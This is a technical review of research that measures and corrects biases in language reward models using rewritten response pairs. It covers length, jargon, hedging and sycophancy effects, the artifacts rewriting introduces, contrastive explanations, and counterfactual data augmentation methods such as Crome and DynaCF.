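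This design uses a single rewrite, so any unrequested change Llama made is part of the result. Llama was rewriting its own text, so its style probably had little effect, but a small model can make mistakes when it expands a solution to nearly three times its length. Fein and colleagues checked the original solutions but don't report checking the verbose ones.

Suppose that a verbose solution containing a mistake beats the incorrect solution half the time. For mistakes alone to explain the losses, they would have to occur in roughly 30% of the rewrites for Skywork-Llama-8B and 80% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The 80% figure is hard to believe, because Llama was given the correct solution. The two reward models also scored the same texts, so the mistake rate can't be both 30% and 80%. Mistakes may have contributed, but they probably don't explain the whole pattern.

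A second rewrite, condensing each verbose solution back to its original length, would give a firmer answer.

Even then, the test would not isolate length. The instruction was to add explanation and context, so the reward models may have penalised irrelevant context or a tedious explanation of easy steps. Win rates also don't show how much the scores changed. A reward model could take a point off every verbose solution without changing the win rate, if the correct solutions had been more than a point ahead.

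### Why the findings on length differ

**No reward model appears in more than one of the three studies**, although some names are similar. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and Fein and colleagues used its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Both are built on Llama 3.1, but Skywork trained them on different preference data. The successor may no longer score longer responses higher, or it may penalise length only in maths.

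**The studies used different texts.** Reber and colleagues used people's film reviews and forum answers, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used GPT-4o's answers to everyday questions, and Fein and colleagues used maths solutions. More detail may improve an answer about exercise but add nothing to a solution that already shows every step. The starting length also matters. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that reward rises with length only up to roughly 100 tokens in a reward model that had not been corrected for length bias. The maths solutions were already longer than that before Llama expanded them.

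**"Longer" means different things in different studies.** Reber and colleagues used nearly the same instruction as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which was to make the response longer and change nothing else. Fein and colleagues asked for a solution at least two to three times as long.

A small average effect is compatible with a 60.1% preference for longer answers because the two are different measures. If the score differences were normally distributed, a 60.1% preference would correspond to an average gain of only about a quarter of their standard deviation.

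Fein and colleagues also correlated reward with length in unedited responses, and their data show how much the measure matters. For RewardBench 2, they pooled responses to different prompts. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, they calculated the correlation among 64 answers to each prompt and averaged the results over prompts.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, same prompt | GSM8K, same question | GSM8K rewrites (change in wins, points) |
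|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −25.0 |

Length correlates much more weakly with reward among answers to the same prompt than in the first column, where all five reward models appear to favour length. For the four newer models, the same-prompt correlations nearly vanish in maths. When Llama rewrote a correct solution to make it longer, those four models ranked it above the incorrect one less often.

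The first column is a rank correlation and the next two are ordinary correlations, so their exact sizes aren't comparable. The pattern in these reward models, which Reber and colleagues didn't test, still supports their claim that comparing unedited responses exaggerates the effect of length. But the DeBERTa model scores longer responses higher by every measure, so its length bias isn't an artifact of comparing unedited responses.

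The most direct way to settle the remaining disagreement would be to run RATE on the same texts with all twelve reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* needed only 200 rewrites for length, so this would take little work. He et al. (2026) also used rewrites with reward models, but to explain individual preferences rather than to estimate the average effect of an attribute such as length.

### When is an effect a fault?

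An analyst needs a standard for how strongly a reward model should respond to an attribute before calling its response a bias. Reber and colleagues don't provide one, so their estimates can't show whether a reward model gives length or complexity too much weight.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward model preferences with human preferences on the same pairs, which changes which results look bad. The models' strongest preference was for structure, at 89.5%, but people had the same preference. The models were nearly indifferent to jargon, choosing the version with it 47.5% of the time, but this represents people poorly because they chose that version only 20.9% of the time.

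Whether reward models overvalue jargon also depends on whose judgments they are compared with. The researchers examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models may therefore have learned how to score jargon from those annotators, whose choices could reflect other qualities of the responses that contained it. The models score jargon slightly too low to match the annotators' choices, but far too high to match those of the raters who saw rewritten pairs.

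When a question has a correct answer, the analyst can use correctness as the standard. Fein and colleagues did this for expressions of uncertainty, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and leaving others as plain statements. The phrase was always the same, so they needed no rewriter and there could be no rewrite artifacts.

They argue that a reward model should score a hedged wrong answer at least as high as a confident wrong one. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored the hedged version higher for only 0.7% of the wrong answers in GSM8K and 2.4% in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The other reward models also mostly favoured confident wrong answers. The clearest exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. Hedging the correct answer lowered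 the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

The two standards can also lead to different conclusions about what seems to be the same attribute. Sycophancy looked harmless when *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared reward models with people, because the models favoured agreeable answers slightly less often than people did. Fein and colleagues instead had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model would otherwise get right. The five reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A reward model can therefore match people on agreeable wording and still often favour a wrong answer that the user suggested.

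## Can rewritten pairs explain a single score or help retrain a reward model?

RATE estimates an average over many responses, but people who use a reward model often want to know why a particular response got its score. An analyst can't tell from that response's own pair of rewrites, because the rewriter's errors cancel only over many pairs.

| Response | True effect of formality | Rewriter's error | RATE difference |
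|---|---|---|---|
| How to file a tax return | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| How to bake bread | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| **Mean** | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

The rewriter happened to add a useful example to the formal tax answer and drop a step from the formal bread answer. The mean is correct, but anyone who tried to explain the second row by itself would conclude that the reward model penalises formality.

Repeating both rewrites many times for the same response and averaging the results reduces random error. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the average of 100 repeats has a standard error of 0.06, and the 200 rewrites would cost about 20 cents at the price Reber and colleagues paid. Averaging doesn't correct a mistake the rewriter makes every time, such as deleting the songs from a list of hit songs.

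Knowing the exact effect of one attribute wouldn't explain a response's whole score, because every response has many other attributes. It is easier to explain why one response outscored another, since only the differences between them can matter.

### Contrastive explanations

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) edit both responses in a comparison and check whether the reward model changes its preference. They use a fixed list of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response, then edits the text around them to make the higher-scored response worse or the lower-scored one better. An edit that reverses the preference is a *counterfactual*, and one that doesn't is a *semifactual*.

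Jiang and colleagues compared two DeBERTa reward models with the same architecture but different training data. In one example, a user asked about a phone number, and both models preferred a response that withheld private information to one that tried to find the number's owner. Making the preferred response less polite, less relevant or less assertive was enough to reverse the first model's preference. Of the five edits that most lowered the response's score from the second model, only those to sensitivity (the handling of private information) and informativeness reversed its preference. The researchers conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice.

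They also calculated how often editing each attribute reversed the preference across many comparisons. On a dataset about harmful requests, the second DeBERTa model was most sensitive to edits that affected harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and whether the response avoided answering. This is encouraging for the method, because only that model, of the three tested, had trained on this dataset.

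The edits, however, are less specific than their labels. The prompt gives GPT-4o both scores and asks it to change the attribute and also to make the response better or worse than the other one. In about a quarter of comparisons on a dataset of requests for help, all 15 edits of the lower-scored response reversed the preference, so one can't tell from those reversals which attribute mattered. Jiang and colleagues also compare each edit with an unedited response, so the comparison still includes rewrite artifacts.

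A reversal also depends on how close the two scores were. An edit that lowers a score by 1 point reverses a comparison decided by 0.5 points but not one decided by 3. A reward model that gives many pairs close scores will therefore seem sensitive to almost any edit.

The explanations are perhaps most useful for finding problems to test separately. In a comparison about betting on dog fights, a rude version of the better response gained reward. Jiang and colleagues then collected 110 responses like "What do you mean?" to which GPT-4o had added "the hell". A reward model built on Pythia, a small open language model, preferred the rude version 75% of the time. The rates were 51% and 56% for the two DeBERTa models, 30% for OffsetBias and 15% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. With only 110 pairs, the DeBERTa rates can't be distinguished from 50%. Off-target changes are probably a smaller problem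 here than in the other edits because the added phrase is so short.

### Adding a behaviour and removing it

A fixed list of behaviours can omit the one that affected the reward. For RewardExplainer, He and colleagues instead train a language model, the *explainer*, to propose specific behaviours. They check each proposal with the two tests described earlier, adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. Both tests use only the direction of the change in reward.

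The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs. It then generates several proposals for each of 4,000 pairs, and further training favours proposals that pass both tests. He and colleagues evaluated it on 300 new pairs, with three proposals per pair. The table gives the success rates for an explainer built on Qwen3-4B, for GPT-4o, and for a version of contrastive explanations in which GPT-4o picks three attributes from the fixed list.

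| Reward model | Source of the explanation | Adding | Removing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Contrastive explanations | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| | GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| | Trained explainer | 65% | 59% | 48% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | Contrastive explanations | 30% | 28% | 23% |
| | GPT-4o | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| | Trained explainer | 59% | 52% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Contrastive explanations | 25% | 26% | 19% |
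| | GPT-4o | 49% | 47% | 38% |
| | Trained explainer | 56% | 53% | 43% |

Explainers built on two other language models had similar two-way rates, between 38% and 45%. So even after training, more than half of the proposals failed at least one test.

An edit with a random effect would pass each test half the time, yet many of the rates are below 50%, probably because proposals that don't distinguish the two responses count as failures. For all three sources, when adding a behaviour raised the reward, removing it lowered the reward in 70% to 78% of cases. The trained explainer may therefore be better mainly at describing real differences between the responses, and not much better at identifying which of those differences affect the reward.

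In one printed example, rewriting the responses reveals a reward model's preference for visible working. The prompt asks for the solution of $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is −1. RM-Mistral-7B gave 4.8 to a response that works through several steps and arrives at 24, and 2.4 to a response that only states 4. Both answers are wrong, but removing the step-by-step explanation from the first response lowered its score by 3.6, and adding one to the second raised its score by 1.3.

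The sizes of these changes can't be read as shares of the gap. The removal lowered the score by more than the full 2.4-point gap, and inserting the three proposed behaviours separately added a total of 2.8 points. The behaviours overlap, since a response that simplifies each step must also have steps.

### Is the two-way test a substitute for a second rewrite?

He and colleagues compare every edited response with its unedited original, so they have no double-rewrite correction. Testing in both directions does give some protection. Suppose each edit adds $d$ to the score through general polish, and the behaviour itself is worth $\tau$. The two changes in score are

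$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \tau + d, \qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = -\tau + d.$$

A behaviour passes both tests only if $\tau > |d|$. With $\tau = 0$ and $d = 0.5$, adding the behaviour and removing it both raise the score, so the proposal correctly fails. The tests also reject real effects smaller than $|d|$.

This protection works only if the polish changes the score by the same amount in both responses, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. An incidental change is likely to improve the lower-scored response, which is often poor, and to damage the higher-scored one, which is often good. If incidental changes add 0.3 to the lower score and subtract 0.3 from the higher one, a behaviour with no effect passes both tests. This may have happened in the example about waves on land, where the rewriter removed an irrelevant question from the weaker response while adding the behaviour.

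The analyst could estimate how common the problem is by making placebo rewrites of both responses and counting how often both scores move in the "right" direction. RATE's correction, in which the rewriter removes the behaviour it has just added, would also work.

### Turning the pairs into training data

If a reward model overvalues an attribute, developers can train it further on rewritten pairs, which is called *counterfactual data augmentation*. The main methods differ in which response they change and what they teach the reward model about that response.

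| Method | Text that changes | Lesson for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Rejected response, to add a bias | Prefer the original chosen response |
| Crome, upgrade | Weaker answer, to improve one quality | Prefer the rewrite |
| Crome, degradation | Stronger answer, to worsen one quality | Prefer the original |
| Crome, neutral pair | The prompt, which becomes an unrelated question | Score both answers equally |
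| DynaCF | Chosen response, by fixed rules | None (the change in score sets the pair's weight) |

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* starts from Skywork pairs in which neither response has a given bias. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add the bias, for example by filling it with jargon, and the reward model learns to keep preferring the original chosen response. The researchers mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual. These training pairs compare an original with a single rewrite, although the researchers measured the biases with double rewrites.

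The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the reward models and people preferred the biased version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not overvalued structure or sycophancy to begin with, so training against them overcorrected.

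In Crome, Srivastava and colleagues avoid having to list the biases in advance. They distinguish *causal attributes*, such as factuality and relevance, which determine how good an answer is, from *spurious attributes*, such as length, which merely accompany good answers in the training data. A language model lists the causal attributes and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one at a time. For a neutral pair whose answers differ in score by $\Delta$, the training loss is

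$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. The researchers keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base, the version of Crome that compares two responses directly reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, against 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier augmentation method. The version that scores each response separately reached 85.5%, against 79.1% with ordinary training and 83.5% with RRM. Its smaller lead over RRM came mostly from safety questions, and RRM did better on the difficult chat questions. Srivastava and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of 32 drafts. GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than the ordinary model's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%.

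DynaCF adds no new preference labels. During training, Liu and colleagues edit the superficial features of a chosen response and measure how much its lead over the rejected response changes. The *sensitivity* $s$ of a pair is the average size of that change, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. The pair's weight in training is then

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.0 higher than the rejected response, and this lead becomes 0.8 and 0.6 after two edits. The average change is 0.3, so the pair gets a weight of 0.7. A pair whose lead depends heavily on formatting gets a weight close to 0.1 and has little influence.

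On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where superficial features are a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one built on Qwen3-8B. An estimate of what a reward model responds to can go out of date during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy was 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. When they updated the sensitivities continually, it was 73.1%.

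### Does successful retraining confirm the estimate?

A reward model can improve after retraining even if the estimate that motivated it was wrong, for example because additional data of any kind may help. He et al. checked this when they used their explainer's findings to retrain three reward models. FsfairX's score on RewardHackBench, a test of superficial preferences, rose from 70.2 to 77.8 with the targeted pairs. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8, achieving about 60% of the same gain. On another benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, ordinary data accounted for only about a third of the gain, so the targeted pairs clearly contributed there.

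That contribution still doesn't show that an estimate is the right size, or even that it measures the attribute it is named after. Suppose RATE gives an effect of 0.4 for length, but 0.3 of that comes from facts the rewriter adds to the longer versions. Training against those versions could lower the estimate to zero by teaching the reward model to penalise added facts, which would make the model worse.

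A more convincing test would use pairs that people had edited to change only length. If the estimate and its label were right, the retrained model's preference for length should be weaker on those pairs too. Comparing the reward model with human votes on the existing rewrites, as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, shows whether it has moved closer to people's preferences, but the voters also react to anything else the rewriter added.

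### Can a reward model learn to detect the rewriter?

In the training pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected responses, so a reward model could get many of these pairs right by penalising GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about jargon or vagueness. The pairs that He and colleagues used for retraining have the same weakness, because GPT-4o again rewrote only the rejected responses.

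A uniform penalty for GPT-4o's style probably doesn't explain the drop in measured bias in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because both responses in each test pair are GPT-4o rewrites and the penalty would cancel. The test therefore also can't show whether the reward model has learned such a penalty. If it has, it would underrate GPT-4o's answers when comparing them with other text, and a chatbot trained on its scores would drift away from GPT-4o's style.

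Crome's design makes this shortcut less useful. The rewrite is the better answer in upgrades and the worse one in degradations, so a constant bonus or penalty for the rewriter's style helps with one kind of pair and hurts with the other. The neutral pairs also make the shortcut less useful, because some of them teach the reward model to score an original and its rewrite equally. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 85.2%, a smaller gain than with Gemini. The method therefore doesn't depend on one rewriter, but each reward model may still have learned its own rewriter's style.

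Developers can check for that by scoring placebo rewrites and their originals before and after retraining. If rewording raised the score by 0.1 before retraining and lowers it by 0.4 afterwards, the reward model has learned to penalise the rewriter's text. Repeating the test with a second rewriter would show whether the penalty is specific to the first or applies to reworded text in general.
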